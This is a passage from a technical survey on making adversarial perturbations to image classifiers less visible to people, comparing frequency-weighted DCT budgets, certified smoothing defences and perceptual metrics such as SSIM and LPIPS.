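A chin rest keeps the viewing distance fixed at 60 cm, and each image pixel should fill exactly one screen pixel. Repeating part of the experiment at 120 cm would test whether the two frequency bands swap order in visibility, as contrast sensitivity predicts. In an online version, people can resize a rectangle on the screen to match a bank card, which gives the pixel size, but the viewing distance will still vary.

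Three bands, two kinds of pattern (adversarial and random), two types of photograph and five strengths give 60 conditions, or 6,000 trials at 100 per condition. Twelve people could do 500 trials each, which would take each person about 40 minutes at five seconds per trial. With 250 photographs of each type, nobody would need to see the same photograph twice.

The standard error of a proportion p from n independent trials is

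$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} ,$$

which is 4.3 percentage points for 75 per cent correct and 100 trials. A 95 per cent interval would run from about 66 to 84 per cent. This is a best case, because differences between people and between photographs add to the error. A mixed-effects model, which estimates these differences separately, gives a more honest interval.

In the curves that Chen, Hou and colleagues fitted, accuracy rises by about 20 percentage points for each doubling of contrast near the threshold. An error of 4 points in measured accuracy therefore shifts the estimated threshold by about 15 per cent. That is easily precise enough to choose between the versions of the DCT threshold formula, whose relative thresholds for a smooth pattern differ almost fivefold.

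The difference between adversarial patterns and their random controls may be much smaller. With 100 trials per condition, the standard error of the difference between two conditions is about 6 points, so only gaps of 12 points or more could be distinguished from noise at a single perturbation strength. With 400 trials per condition, gaps of about 6 points could be distinguished.

New observers could then see the same images in a single-image task. Half the images would be clean, and each person would see a given photograph only once. The task could use attention checks and ratings like those in the *SCOOTER* protocol with little change. If smooth perturbations are obvious beside the original but look like natural colour or lighting when the image is seen alone, the difference in detection between the two tasks should be largest in the lowest frequency band.

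## Setting a budget separately for each frequency

Visibility thresholds can themselves serve as the limits on an attack. Each DCT coefficient of the perturbation then gets its own allowance, which is large at frequencies people see poorly and small at frequencies they see well. If t_i is the threshold for the coefficient δ̂_i, the ratio |δ̂_i|/t_i gives the coefficient's size as a multiple of the smallest visible change. A frequency-weighted budget limits either the largest of these ratios or a pooled norm of all of them:

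$$\max_i\frac{|\hat\delta_i|}{t_i}\le\lambda\qquad\text{or}\qquad\Big(\sum_i\Big(\frac{|\hat\delta_i|}{t_i}\Big)^{\beta}\Big)^{1/\beta}\le B .$$

The first budget allows every coefficient to be at its limit at once, even if the combined pattern is easy to see, while the second sets one limit that all the coefficients share. Watson's pooling exponent of about 4 probably fits human vision better than β = 2, but 2 is easier to work with and gives the ordinary L2 budget when all the thresholds are equal.

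### Projecting onto the two budgets

Many attacks take a gradient step that may exceed the budget and then project the result, which means moving it to the nearest perturbation inside the budget. The orthonormal DCT preserves L2 distances, so the nearest set of coefficients also gives the nearest set of pixel changes.

For the largest-ratio budget, the attack takes the DCT of the perturbation, clips each coefficient to the range from −λt_i to λt_i, and transforms back. Clipping is exact here because no coefficient's limit depends on the others.

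The weighted L2 budget has the shape of an ellipsoid, which is long in the directions where thresholds are high. Suppose the coefficients after the gradient step are z_i. The projection looks for the x_i that minimise Σ(x_i − z_i)² while keeping Σ(x_i/t_i)² at or below B². Adding the constraint with a multiplier μ and setting the derivative to zero gives

$$x_i=\frac{t_i^2}{t_i^2+\mu}\,z_i ,\qquad\text{where}\qquad \sum_i\frac{t_i^2z_i^2}{(t_i^2+\mu)^2}=B^2 .$$

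If the step is already inside the budget, μ is zero and nothing changes. Otherwise, the sum on the right falls steadily as μ grows, so repeated halving of an interval finds the right value quickly. Every coefficient shrinks, and those with the lowest thresholds shrink most. (With β = 4, each coefficient solves a cubic equation instead.)

For example, a block might have three coefficients of 12. With Deng and Karam's thresholds for viewing from 60 cm, the ratios of coefficient to threshold are about 1.0, 3.8 and 0.3. If both budgets have a limit of 1, the middle ratio is far over it, and the ellipsoid projection needs a μ of about 53.

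| Coefficient | Threshold | Before | After clipping | After ellipsoid projection | After rescaling everything |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| (0, 1) | 12.2 | 12 | 12 | 8.8 | 3.1 |
| (1, 3) | 3.2 | 12 | 3.2 | 1.9 | 3.1 |
| (7, 7) | 34.4 | 12 | 12 | 11.5 | 3.1 |

The last column shows a shortcut that Erdemir, Bickford and colleagues (2021) use for weighted norms in *Adversarial Robustness with Non-uniform Perturbations*. They divide the whole perturbation by a single number so that it fits the weighted L2 budget. The result meets the budget but is not the nearest point in it to the original perturbation. In this example it keeps only about 13 per cent of the energy that the exact projection keeps, so an attack that uses the shortcut may look weaker than the budget allows.

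As with a frequency mask, clipping pixel values afterwards can push some coefficients back over their limits, so the attack may have to alternate between limiting the coefficients and clipping the pixels.

### Attacks limited by visibility thresholds

Deng and Karam used the largest-ratio budget to make a universal perturbation, a single pattern that an attacker can add to any image. They let each coefficient change by up to twice its threshold and trained the pattern on 10,000 ImageNet pictures. They then measured the fooling rate, the share of 50,000 other pictures whose predicted class changed. For comparison, they trained an ordinary universal perturbation that could change each pixel value by up to 10 grey levels.

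They divided the 64 coefficients of each block into three bands by the sum of each coefficient's two indices. The last column of this table gives the RMS change when every coefficient in the band is at its limit.

| Band | Sum of indices | Coefficients | Limits in grey levels | Largest RMS change |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Low | 0–3 | 10 | 6.9–34.6 | 6.7 |
| Middle | 4–10 | 44 | 6.3–26.2 | 13.7 |
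| High | 11–14 | 10 | 33.2–68.8 | 17.9 |

The next table gives fooling rates for five image classifiers.

| Classifier | Pixel limit of 10 | Middle band | Middle and high bands | All bands |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| VGG16 | 84.8% | 86.4% | 90.1% | 93.5% |
| ResNet50 | 84.2% | 84.9% | 91.7% | 93.6% |
| ResNet152 | 77.0% | 83.1% | 90.2% | 92.7% |
| GoogLeNet | 69.4% | 72.8% | 82.3% | 85.8% |
| Inception v3 | 55.1% | 60.9% | 71.3% | 82.7% |

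The middle band alone did much better than the low or high band alone, but it has more than four times as many coefficients as either, so this doesn't show that middle frequencies are especially effective. Leaving out the low band made results only 1.9 percentage points worse on ResNet50 but 11.4 points worse on Inception v3.

The comparison with the ordinary perturbation was not at equal energy either. A pixel limit of 10 allows an RMS change of at most 10, while the limits for the middle and high bands together allow about 22. The actual RMS change was probably well below 22, because Deng and Karam found that high-frequency coefficients tended to stay away from their limits. A frequency-weighted budget is meant to allow extra energy where people can't see it, so the higher fooling rates count in the method's favour only if the patterns are harder to see.

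Deng and Karam judged visibility from example images and report no test with observers. They describe the perturbation in the middle and high bands as nearly imperceptible, and the one in all bands as about as visible as an ordinary perturbation. The low-band perturbation produced visible colour artefacts on the ground in one picture. The high-frequency patterns were sparse but intense in places, which is possible because the budget doesn't directly limit the change to any single pixel.

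They conclude that people are more sensitive to the low-frequency part under these limits. If that is right, the thresholds for low frequencies are too high, because a pattern at twice its threshold should be faint at any frequency. The error could arise because the formula describes luminance, while the artefacts were in colour, or because its values at the lowest frequencies rest on little evidence. If the limit at (1, 3) stayed the same, using the relative thresholds that Watson and colleagues measured on single blocks would lower the limit at (0, 1) from 24.5 to about 5.

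When the attack used all frequency bands, many low-frequency coefficients ended exactly at their maximum, and Deng and Karam infer that the best values for the attack lay beyond it. Small errors in the low-frequency thresholds would therefore directly affect how visible the perturbation is.

Wang, Feng and colleagues (2020), in *Perception Improvement for Free*, tested visibility with people. They adapted three transfer attacks so that each change to a DCT coefficient was proportional to a just-noticeable difference. These thresholds depend on the photograph as well as the frequency, because the visibility model multiplies a contrast sensitivity factor by a factor for local masking.

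Ten volunteers each saw attacked images beside the originals for two seconds and rated them from 1 ("visually bad and very disturbing") to 5 (almost imperceptible distortion). The average rating was 1.79 for the plain fast gradient sign method and 3.79 for its frequency version. For the other two attacks, the frequency version raised the average from 2.12 to 3.80 and from 2.15 to 3.58. The average success rates in each pair differed by at most two percentage points, so the better ratings didn't come from a weaker attack on average.

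Part of the improvement came from hiding changes in textured areas. Wang and colleagues also tested a pixel-based version that allowed larger changes in those areas but did not weight them by frequency, and it scored between 2.88 and 3.17. The DCT version scored 0.4 to 0.9 points higher, but the two versions use different masking models, so frequency weighting may not account for all of the difference.

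An average rating just under 4 corresponds to "slight perceptual distortion", so many of the changes were probably still visible. The ratings have no baseline because the volunteers never rated an unaltered copy.

The average success rates also don't show that the effect differed by type of model. For the strongest of the three attacks, the frequency version lowered the success rate from about 67 to 55 per cent on ordinary models and raised it from about 32 to 46 per cent on adversarially trained ones. Someone who cares mainly about undefended models would therefore get better-looking images but a noticeably lower success rate.

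The thresholds in this attack set only the relative strength of each frequency and are not strict limits. The published procedure multiplies the gradient by the threshold and by a strength factor, then adds the result to the image without clipping it. The strength factor was 50 for the one-step attack and 6 or 6.5 for the other two. Because the size of the change also depends on the size of the gradient, a factor of 50 does not mean a change of 50 times the visibility threshold. Two papers that both mention just-noticeable differences may therefore use very different budgets.

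### Penalising changes to the low-frequency part

An attack can also discourage changes at visible frequencies without capping them. *Frequency-driven Imperceptible Adversarial Attack on Semantic Similarity* (Luo, Lin and colleagues, 2022) introduced SSAH, an attack that penalizes any change to the low-frequency part of the image. The rest of the attack's objective pushes the network's internal representation of the image away from that of the original.

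To separate the low frequencies, they use the Haar wavelet, which has a simple effect. It replaces each 2 × 2 square of pixels with its average. If φ(x) is the image after this averaging, the penalty is

$$\|\phi(x)-\phi(x')\|_1 ,$$

multiplied by a weight of 0.1. A change that raises two pixels in a square and lowers the other two by the same amount costs nothing. A change that brightens the whole square pays in full.

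"Low frequency" here covers a much wider range than in the attacks of Guo and colleagues. On the screen assumed earlier, viewed from 60 cm, the finest stripes along one axis have 16.5 cycles per degree, and the wavelet divides the range at about half that. Frequencies up to roughly 8 cycles per degree therefore count as "low", including the peak of luminance sensitivity. (The division is gradual, and a wave exactly at the boundary keeps half its energy in the averages.) The penalty should work well on large photographs because it moves energy above the frequencies people see best.

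The penalty should work less well on CIFAR-10 pictures. When such a picture is enlarged to 224 screen pixels across, the boundary falls to about 1.2 cycles per degree and the highest frequency to about 2.4. The penalty then pushes the perturbation into a range where people may see luminance changes very well.

Luo and colleagues also use the averaged image to measure visibility. Their LF measure is the L2 size of the change in φ(x), averaged over the test images. On ImageNet, adding the penalty reduced this measure from 1.05 to 0.06, while the success rate fell only from 98.6 to 98.0 per cent.

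Some of the L2 values in the same comparison are too large to be ordinary norms. One is 92, for a momentum attack at 8/255, but the L2 norm of a perturbation within that limit cannot exceed about 12 on a 224-pixel colour image. The L2 and LF values are probably both squared norms. If so, the penalty reduced the low-frequency share of the perturbation's energy from about 45 to 3 per cent. The RMS change was about 1 grey level with or without the penalty, so either version would be hard to see in most photographs.

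The evidence on appearance is image-quality measures and example pictures, with the perturbations themselves shown magnified 25 times. Luo and colleagues say that a Carlini-Wagner perturbation is easy to see on a smooth background. That seems doubtful for an ordinary viewer, because the perturbation averages under 1 grey level RMS on ImageNet. However, changes concentrated in one area could be much stronger than the average.

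Researchers still use the LF measure. *Pareto-Improving Adversarial Attacks with Primal-Dual Regularization* reports it as one of nine measures of stealth. The paper adds a term to existing transfer attacks to discourage pixel changes from reaching the maximum, and LF fell by 15.1 per cent on average across seven attacks. It calculates LF as the average absolute difference between the low-frequency wavelet coefficients, so its numbers can't be compared directly with those of Luo and colleagues.

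That drop in LF came mostly from weaker perturbations, not from moving their energy to higher frequencies. The signal-to-noise ratios in the same paper imply that the RMS change also fell by about 15 per cent on average, and weakening a perturbation by 15 per cent at every frequency lowers its LF score by 15 per cent.

Dividing LF by the RMS change removes this effect. The resulting ratio is about 55 per cent higher for OPS, the most successful attack in the comparison, than for projected gradient descent. OPS apparently puts a larger share of its energy into coarse patterns, but the raw scores don't separate this from its greater overall strength. A paper that reports LF should therefore report this ratio too. The ratio would still describe only the perturbation, and the paper says that none of its measures coincides with human perception and calls for studies with people.

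### Matching the photograph's own spectrum

IFAP, a December 2025 method by Masatomo Yoshida and Masahiro Okuda, sets its limits from the image instead of from fixed thresholds. According to Doshisha University's *Stress-Testing AI Vision Systems* (2026), the method first computes a perturbation from the model's gradients and then shapes it with the DCT. An envelope taken from the image's spectrum guides the perturbation's strength at every frequency, so the noise has the same overall spectral shape as the image.

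This permits a lot of low-frequency energy, because photographs contain a lot of it. *Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification from the Perspective of the Frequency Domain* (2025) describes the amplitude spectrum of images as low-pass and following a power law. If amplitude were exactly proportional to one divided by the frequency, a perturbation with the same spectrum, ignoring average brightness, would have about 70 per cent of its energy below a cutoff of one eighth of the image width, compared with about 1.6 per cent for white noise. SSAH would penalise nearly all of that 70 per cent.

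Both approaches have some basis in human vision. Thresholds like Deng and Karam's come from sensitivity on a plain background, while the case for IFAP depends on the photograph masking the perturbation. Fixed weightings also differ in how they treat the lowest frequencies. SSAH discourages changes there, while Deng and Karam's formula allows larger changes there than at middle frequencies.

Watson's masking rule shows where a budget that follows the image would go wrong. Suppose the budget allows each coefficient to change by a fixed fraction κ of the image's own coefficient c. Where masking is active, the masked threshold is |c|^w t^(1−w), and the change as a multiple of that threshold is

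$$\frac{\kappa|c|}{|c|^{w}t^{1-w}}=\kappa\left(\frac{|c|}{t}\right)^{1-w} .$$

A proportional budget would keep visibility equal across frequencies only if w were 1, but the measured values are about 0.4 to 0.7. If one image coefficient is 100 times as large as another with the same unmasked threshold, the budget allows a change 100 times as large, but the masked threshold is only 25 times as high if w is 0.7 and 6 times as high if w is 0.4. The budget therefore allows too much change where the image has most energy, which is nearly always at low frequencies. IFAP's envelope may not be strictly proportional, but the closer it is to proportional, the more this problem applies.

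An envelope calculated from the spectrum of the whole picture also does not account for where the texture is. If the lower half shows gravel, the envelope would allow strong noise in the clear sky above it. Calculating the envelope separately for small areas would avoid this.

An experiment could help to decide between the two approaches. It would halve a photograph's contrast around its average brightness, which halves every coefficient except the average, and measure the threshold for the same low-frequency perturbation in both versions. If thresholds are fixed, the two measurements should be the same. If visibility depends on the ratio to the image's own spectrum, the threshold in the low-contrast version should be half as high. Watson's rule predicts about 62 per cent of the original threshold if w is 0.7, and 76 per cent if it is 0.4. Repeating the test with middle and high frequencies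 would show whether the same rule holds across frequencies.

According to Doshisha University, IFAP's images were closer to the originals in structure and texture than those from earlier methods, and its perturbations survived JPEG compression and blurring better. One would expect noise with a lot of low-frequency energy to survive both better.

Yoshida and Okuda also developed a measure that uses cosine similarity to compare the spectral shape of the noise with that of the image. This measure should favour a method that fits its noise to the image's spectrum. Cosine similarity also stays the same when a perturbation becomes ten times stronger, so the measure can't show whether anyone would see the noise. LF is similarly biased towards SSAH, which minimises almost the same quantity. Ratings from observers would allow a fairer comparison of the two methods.

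### Displays, blocks and colour

A budget based on thresholds depends on the viewing distance and the size of the picture on the screen. In Deng and Karam's formula, the threshold at (7, 7) falls from 34.4 to about 6.4 when the viewer moves from 60 cm away to 30 cm.

A pixel norm does not depend on viewing distance, which is one reason it remains convenient. A cautious designer could choose a range of distances and use the lowest threshold in that range for each coefficient. For 60 to 120 cm, this gives allowances of about 5.9 at (0, 0), 4.2 at (0, 1), 3.2 at (1, 3) and 34.4 at (7, 7). The three smoother patterns have fairly similar allowances, and only the finest has a much larger one. The wider the range, the closer the budget comes to a plain L2 norm. If the range starts at 30 cm, even the allowance at (7, 7) is at most 6.4.

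Dividing the image into 8 × 8 blocks can produce the chessboard pattern described earlier. When the limits are set at twice the threshold, neighbouring blocks can differ in brightness by nearly 9 grey levels even though each block is within its budget.

The budget also depends on where the blocks begin. Cropping four pixels from the left of the image moves the block borders, which changes the perturbation's coefficients and may put them outside the limits. A DCT of the whole image has no internal borders, but it can't easily adjust to texture in one part of it. Overlapping blocks are a reasonable compromise, but each pixel then belongs to several blocks, so the simple clipping step is no longer an exact projection.

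Colour needs its own thresholds. Wang and colleagues calculate theirs from a greyscale version of the image and copy them to the red, green and blue channels. They chose this simple model deliberately, but it gives the same ratios to very different changes. Raising all three channels by the same amount brightens the picture, while raising red and lowering green mainly changes its colour.

A better budget would first convert the perturbation to one luminance channel and two colour channels, and set separate thresholds for each. Smooth colour patches would have a much lower limit than they do now, and very fine colour noise a higher one. Clipping in the converted channels still enforces the limits. But the usual conversions do not preserve L2 distances, so the clipped perturbation may not be the allowed one nearest to the unclipped perturbation in red, green and blue. This matters little for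 an attack because it only needs a perturbation within the budget.

### Training and guarantees with an ellipsoid

Adversarial training has to match the shape of the budget. With a frequency-weighted budget, the network trains on stronger perturbations at high frequencies and weaker ones near the peak of human sensitivity. It may therefore remain vulnerable to an ordinary L2 attack at 5 cycles per degree, even if it resists every perturbation within the weighted budget.

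Erdemir and colleagues tested unequal budgets on data other than images. They trained networks to detect malicious software, credit risk and spam, allowing larger changes in some features than in others. They based the weights on expert knowledge, on how strongly each feature predicted the answer, or on correlations between features. With perturbations of about the same average L2 size, they found that networks trained with weighted budgets resisted realistic attacks better than those trained with a uniform budget. The weights reflected how real attackers behave in those settings, so visibility thresholds would bring a similar benefit for images only if attackers try to stay invisible.

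Some defences come with a proof that no perturbation within a given size can change the answer. Randomized smoothing is the main such defence for large networks. It classifies many copies of the image, each with different random noise added, and returns the most common answer. The proof usually covers all perturbations up to a certain L2 norm.

Eiras, Alfarra and colleagues (2021), in *ANCER*, extend it to ellipsoids. Let Σ be the covariance matrix of the noise, which gives its variance in every direction. If the most common class has probability p_A and the next has p_B, the answer stays the same for every perturbation with

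$$\sqrt{\delta^{\mathsf T}\Sigma^{-1}\delta}\ \le\ \tfrac12\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right) ,$$

where Φ⁻¹ is the function that turned hit rates into d-prime. Now suppose the noise in each DCT coefficient has a standard deviation of s times the threshold t_i. The left side becomes the weighted L2 norm of the perturbation divided by s, so the guarantee covers exactly the kind of ellipsoid used for the weighted budget. The reason is simple. Dividing every coefficient by its threshold turns the shaped noise into ordinary noise of equal strength in all directions, and the usual proof then applies.

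Shaping the noise by Deng and Karam's thresholds gives the defender more protection against changes that people hardly see, but less against changes they see easily. With an RMS of 64 grey levels on a 224-pixel colour image, p_A of 99 per cent and p_B of 1 per cent, ordinary noise gives a guarantee up to an L2 norm of about 149 in every direction. Under the same conditions, the shaped noise gives about 435 for a pattern at (7, 7) but only 40 for one at (1, 3).

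Reporting only an L2 radius would make the shaped noise look much worse. The largest ball that fits inside an ellipsoid touches it in its narrowest direction, so the ball's radius here is about 40. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Anisotropic Randomized Smoothing* (2022) notes that this radius depends only on the smallest variance. *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (2025) distinguishes the certified radius from the full certified region, which can be much larger.

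Eiras and colleagues suggest comparing volumes instead, using an average radius based on the geometric mean of the noise levels in all directions. With the same probabilities and RMS, uneven noise always gives a smaller average radius than even noise because its geometric mean is smaller. For Deng and Karam's thresholds, the average radius is about 69 per cent of the ordinary radius. Shaped noise would therefore have a larger volume only if the network classified the noisy images more reliably, which could happen if it depends little on the frequencies that receive the most noise. Volume also treats every direction as equally important, so it isn't a good measure of protection against invisible changes.

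The guarantee is weak for perturbations spread over many coefficients. In the example, it covers perturbations with a weighted norm of up to about 12.6. If only one coefficient changes, it can reach about 12.6 times its threshold, which would probably be visible on a plain background. But if all 150,528 coefficients of a colour image this size change equally relative to their thresholds, each can reach only about 3 per cent of its threshold. The guarantee therefore covers very little of the largest-ratio budget in Deng and Karam's attack, where every coefficient may be at twice its threshold.

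Fixed thresholds have a practical advantage here over a method like IFAP because they give every image the same noise distribution, so the proof applies directly. If the noise depends on the image, an attacked image may get different noise from the original, and the proof no longer compares two outputs of the same smoothed classifier. Eiras and colleagues, who choose the noise separately for each test image, address this by storing earlier inputs and their certified regions, but they acknowledge that this dependence on the data is a major drawback. Thresholds that account for masking describe human vision better, but using them for certification would create the same problem.

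## Using SSIM, LPIPS and other perceptual distances

Frequency-weighted budgets need a table of thresholds and a known viewing distance. Many attack papers avoid both by scoring the finished image with an existing similarity measure. SSIM compares local brightness and contrast, LPIPS compares activations inside a neural network, and colour distance compares the images pixel by pixel. When a perturbation's energy stays the same but shifts from high to low frequencies, SSIM usually improves, the average colour distance hardly changes, and LPIPS can improve or worsen.

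### Local means and variances in SSIM

SSIM, the structural similarity index, compares a small window around each pixel in the two images. *Understanding SSIM* (2020), a critical analysis, gives the standard settings. The window is 11 × 11 pixels, with Gaussian weights that have a standard deviation of 1.5 pixels. If the two windows have means μ_A and μ_B, variances σ_A² and σ_B², and covariance σ_AB, then

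$$\mathrm{SSIM}=\frac{2\mu_A\mu_B+C_1}{\mu_A^2+\mu_B^2+C_1}\cdot\frac{2\sigma_{AB}+C_2}{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2+C_2} .$$

For pixel values from 0 to 255, C₁ is about 6.5 and C₂ about 58.5. The final score is the average over all windows, and identical images score 1.

The first factor compares brightness and the second compares the pattern around it. Suppose that a perturbation has mean m and variance v inside a window, and is uncorrelated with the photograph there. If the photograph has mean μ and variance σ², the two factors become

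$$1-\frac{m^2}{\mu^2+(\mu+m)^2+C_1}\qquad\text{and}\qquad 1-\frac{v}{2\sigma^2+v+C_2} .$$

A smooth perturbation hardly varies within SSIM's 11-pixel window, so nearly all of it contributes to m, the mean change. The formula divides m² by roughly twice the squared brightness, which is about 35,000 at mid-grey. Fine grain averages out within the window and contributes instead to v, the variance of the change, which is divided by a number that can be little more than 100 in a clear sky. On plain mid-grey, brightening a window by 8 grey levels therefore lowers SSIM by 0.002, while grain with an RMS change of 8 lowers it by 0.52.

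Waves between these extremes affect both factors. A wave of f cycles per pixel puts a share exp(−4π²s²f²) of its energy into the local means and the rest into the local variances, where s is the window's standard deviation of 1.5 pixels. The next table applies this to a grey wave with an RMS change of 8 on a 224-pixel image, over plain mid-grey and over texture with a standard deviation of 30.

| Cycles per image | Cycles per degree at 60 cm | SSIM on plain grey | SSIM on texture |
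|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.996 | 0.998 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.97 | 0.997 |
| 14 | 2.1 | 0.77 | 0.99 |
| 28 | 4.1 | 0.55 | 0.97 |
| 112 | 16.5 | 0.48 | 0.97 |

SSIM falls steadily as frequency rises, even though people see the finest wave much less well than the one at 4 cycles per degree. Requiring an attack to keep SSIM high therefore favors smooth changes, whether or not they are harder to see. These results are calculated from the formula rather than measured on attacks, and real perturbations may correlate with the photograph.

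MS-SSIM, a multi-scale version, repeats the contrast and structure comparison on five copies of the image, each smaller than the last. In the smallest copy, a 224-pixel image is 14 pixels wide and the four-cycle wave repeats every 3.5 pixels. The wave is fine detail at that scale, so MS-SSIM should fall for smooth patches that barely change SSIM.

Researchers disagree about whether SSIM's brightness factor reflects human vision. The factor depends mainly on the relative change in brightness, so *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Structural Similarity* (2021) relates it to Weber's law, under which the smallest noticeable change grows in proportion to the background brightness. *Understanding SSIM* objects that Weber's law describes a pattern against its background in one image, not differences between two images. It also notes that people generally take a score of 0.99 or more to mean that two images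 are indistinguishable. By the formula, however, a mid-grey image can become about 19 grey levels brighter before its score drops to 0.99, and most people would see that change beside the original.

SSIM can also miss changes in colour, because the usual procedure converts both images to greyscale first. A change that keeps the grey value the same doesn't lower the score. *Understanding SSIM* shows three pairs of plainly different colours that still score about 0.99. Smooth coloured patches, the most typical result of a low-frequency attack, can therefore get an excellent SSIM score both because they are smooth and because the greyscale conversion can hide their colour.

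### Colour distance pixel by pixel

The standard formula for colour distance, CIEDE2000, first converts each pixel to a lightness and two colour coordinates. From these it calculates the differences in lightness (ΔL′), chroma or vividness (ΔC′), and hue (ΔH′), and combines them:

$$\Delta E=\sqrt{\Big(\frac{\Delta L'}{k_LS_L}\Big)^2+\Big(\frac{\Delta C'}{k_CS_C}\Big)^2+\Big(\frac{\Delta H'}{k_HS_H}\Big)^2+R_T\frac{\Delta C'}{k_CS_C}\frac{\Delta H'}{k_HS_H}} .$$

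The S terms rescale the differences so that two colour differences with the same ΔE look about equally large, even for different colours. The k terms adjust for viewing conditions and are usually 1. R_T is a correction that matters mainly for blues.

The formula doesn't use neighbouring pixels, so the coarse and fine chessboards from the start have exactly the same average colour distance on a plain background. In a photograph, the averages can differ slightly because the S terms depend on the colour underneath. In an attack such as PerC-AL, which *DASH* describes as optimising perceptual colour distance, the distance favours colours that people confuse but does not itself favour one frequency over another.

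### What LPIPS takes from its network

LPIPS, or learned perceptual image patch similarity, runs both images through an image classifier and compares the internal signals at several layers. At each position, a layer produces a vector of activations, with one number for each feature detector, or channel. LPIPS scales every vector to length 1 and measures how far apart the two images' vectors are. *Optical Flow for Video Super-Resolution* (2022) restates the original formula as

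$$D=\sum_l\frac{1}{H_lW_l}\sum_{h,w}\big\|w_l\odot(\hat F^{\,l}_{hw}-\hat F^{\,l}_{0,hw})\big\|_2^2 ,$$

where F̂ and F̂₀ are the scaled activations for the two images, H_l and W_l are the height and width of layer l, and w_l gives each channel a learned weight.

For a small perturbation δ, the network's features change by approximately Jδ, where J is the matrix of their sensitivities to each pixel. The LPIPS distance then behaves like a weighted L2 norm of δ, with weights that depend on the network and the photograph. A sinusoidal perturbation gets a high score if the network's filters respond strongly to its frequency, but classifier training does not require those responses to match the human eye's. *Why Are Deep Representations Good Perceptual Quality Features?* (2018) shows that one channel of a network responds more than another near the peak of human contrast sensitivity.

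The learned channel weights could correct some of this mismatch. Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*, fitted them to a collection of 484,000 human judgements. In most of these, people chose which of two distorted patches looked closer to the original. The distortions included shifts in lightness and colour and several types of noise, but not adversarial perturbations. The patches were only 64 pixels wide. A wave with fewer than 3.5 cycles across a 224-pixel image doesn't complete a cycle in such a patch, so the judgements may provide little evidence about how visible such waves are.

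The scaling to length 1 may help LPIPS account for masking. Suppose a photograph excites one channel and a perturbation adds 1 to a second channel. The scaled vector moves by 0.77 if the photograph excites the first channel with a strength of 1, but by only 0.10 if the strength is 10. The same perturbation therefore adds less to the LPIPS distance in strong texture, where it is also harder for people to see. This explanation is plausible but untested.

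### Tests against human contrast data

In *Evaluating quality metrics through the lenses of psychophysical measurements of low-level vision*, Hammou, Cai and colleagues (2025) tested 34 similarity measures on the kinds of patterns that vision scientists show to people. To test contrast detection, they used each measure to compare a plain image with the same image plus a small patch of stripes, at many frequencies and contrasts. A measure with human-like sensitivity should give the same value to all patterns whose contrast is the same multiple of the visibility threshold. They used a correlation to score how closely each measure did this, with thresholds from *castleCSF*, a model of human contrast sensitivity.

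The table gives some of their results. The masking column uses a background of random noise. The last column is an error, so lower is better there. It covers only measures that process colour. PSNR (peak signal-to-noise ratio) is a rescaled pixel error, and ColorVideoVDP is a model of visible differences that accounts for the display.

| Measure | Contrast detection | Masking by noise | Colour-matching error |
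|---|---:|---:|---:|
| PSNR on luminance | 0.43 | 0.47 | – |
| SSIM | 0.06 | 0.57 | – |
| MS-SSIM | 0.68 | 0.54 | – |
| CIEDE2000 | 0.43 | 0.47 | 0.59 |
| FLIP | 0.72 | 0.48 | 0.39 |
| LPIPS with AlexNet | 0.39 | 0.84 | 0.46 |
| LPIPS with VGG | 0.29 | 0.90 | 0.51 |
| ColorVideoVDP | 0.89 | 0.57 | 0.03 |

The results match what the metrics' formulas predict. SSIM responded mostly to high frequencies, MS-SSIM came closer to the human curve, and CIEDE2000 responded equally at every frequency. FLIP and sCIELAB, which filter the images before comparing colours, were too sensitive to low frequencies because they use a simplified contrast sensitivity function that doesn't fall there. LPIPS peaked at intermediate frequencies, but not where human sensitivity peaks. ColorVideoVDP had an advantage in the detection test because it is built on *castleCSF*, the model that supplied the thresholds.

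LPIPS did best at predicting how noise hides a pattern, which is where the other metrics were weakest. It may therefore be more accurate for grain on gravel than for comparing the visibility of smooth and grainy changes in a sky. Hammou and colleagues also found that LPIPS generally overstates colour differences relative to light-dark ones, while CIEDE2000 does the opposite for large differences. The two could therefore give conflicting results for a smooth coloured patch even if both are working as intended.

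Apparent contrast evens out across frequencies once patterns are well above the detection threshold, and none of the 34 measures reproduced this change. PSNR and CIEDE2000 match human perception at high contrast, but only because they ignore frequency at every contrast. A plain pixel norm could therefore be less misleading about frequency at 16/255, where much of a perturbation is already visible, than it is near the threshold.

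### LPIPS as an attack budget

Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, proposed a threat model in which the attacker may make any change that people can't see. No formula describes that set exactly, so they approximate it with LPIPS. Their neural perceptual threat model allows an image x̃ if the model misclassifies it and

$$d(x,\tilde x)=\|\phi(x)-\phi(\tilde x)\|_2\le\epsilon .$$

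Here φ lists all the scaled activations, with each layer divided by the square root of its number of positions. This version has no learned weights and takes a square root, so a bound of 0.5 does not correspond to a score of 0.5 from the original formula.

Their first attack, perceptual projected gradient descent (PPGD), looks for the step δ that most increases the classifier's error while moving at most η in LPIPS. If g is the gradient of the error, the best step to a first approximation is

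$$\delta^*=\eta\,\frac{(J^{\mathsf T}J)^{-1}g}{\|(J^{+})^{\mathsf T}g\|_2} ,$$

where J⁺ is the pseudoinverse of J. Computing these inverses directly would take too long, so Laidlaw and colleagues approximate the step with five rounds of the conjugate gradient method, which needs only products of JᵀJ with a vector.

When a step takes the image outside the budget, there are two ways to bring it back. Bisection searches the straight line between the original and the attacked image, halving the interval ten times to find a point at the budget's limit. Newton's method starts from the attacked image and moves along the gradient of the distance, usually reaching the budget in two or three steps. The choice can greatly affect the attack's strength. Against one classifier trained to resist such attacks, PPGD with an AlexNet bound reduced accuracy to 45.2 per cent with bisection and 28.7 per cent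 with Newton's method.

Neither method is guaranteed to find the nearest allowed image, because the set of images within an LPIPS limit can have a complicated shape. An attacker can still always meet the limit by shrinking the perturbation, because the LPIPS distance falls continuously to zero along the line back to the original image, though the smaller perturbation may no longer fool the classifier. *DASH* states that it is impossible to clip an image strictly to an SSIM or LPIPS limit, which is too strong a claim for LPIPS.

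A second attack, the Lagrangian perceptual attack (LPA), adds a penalty of λ max(0, d − ε) to its objective. The penalty applies only when the perceptual distance d exceeds the limit ε. The attack runs for five rounds, raising λ tenfold whenever the result is still over the limit, and projects the final result back within the limit if necessary.

### Human judgements of LPIPS-bounded attacks

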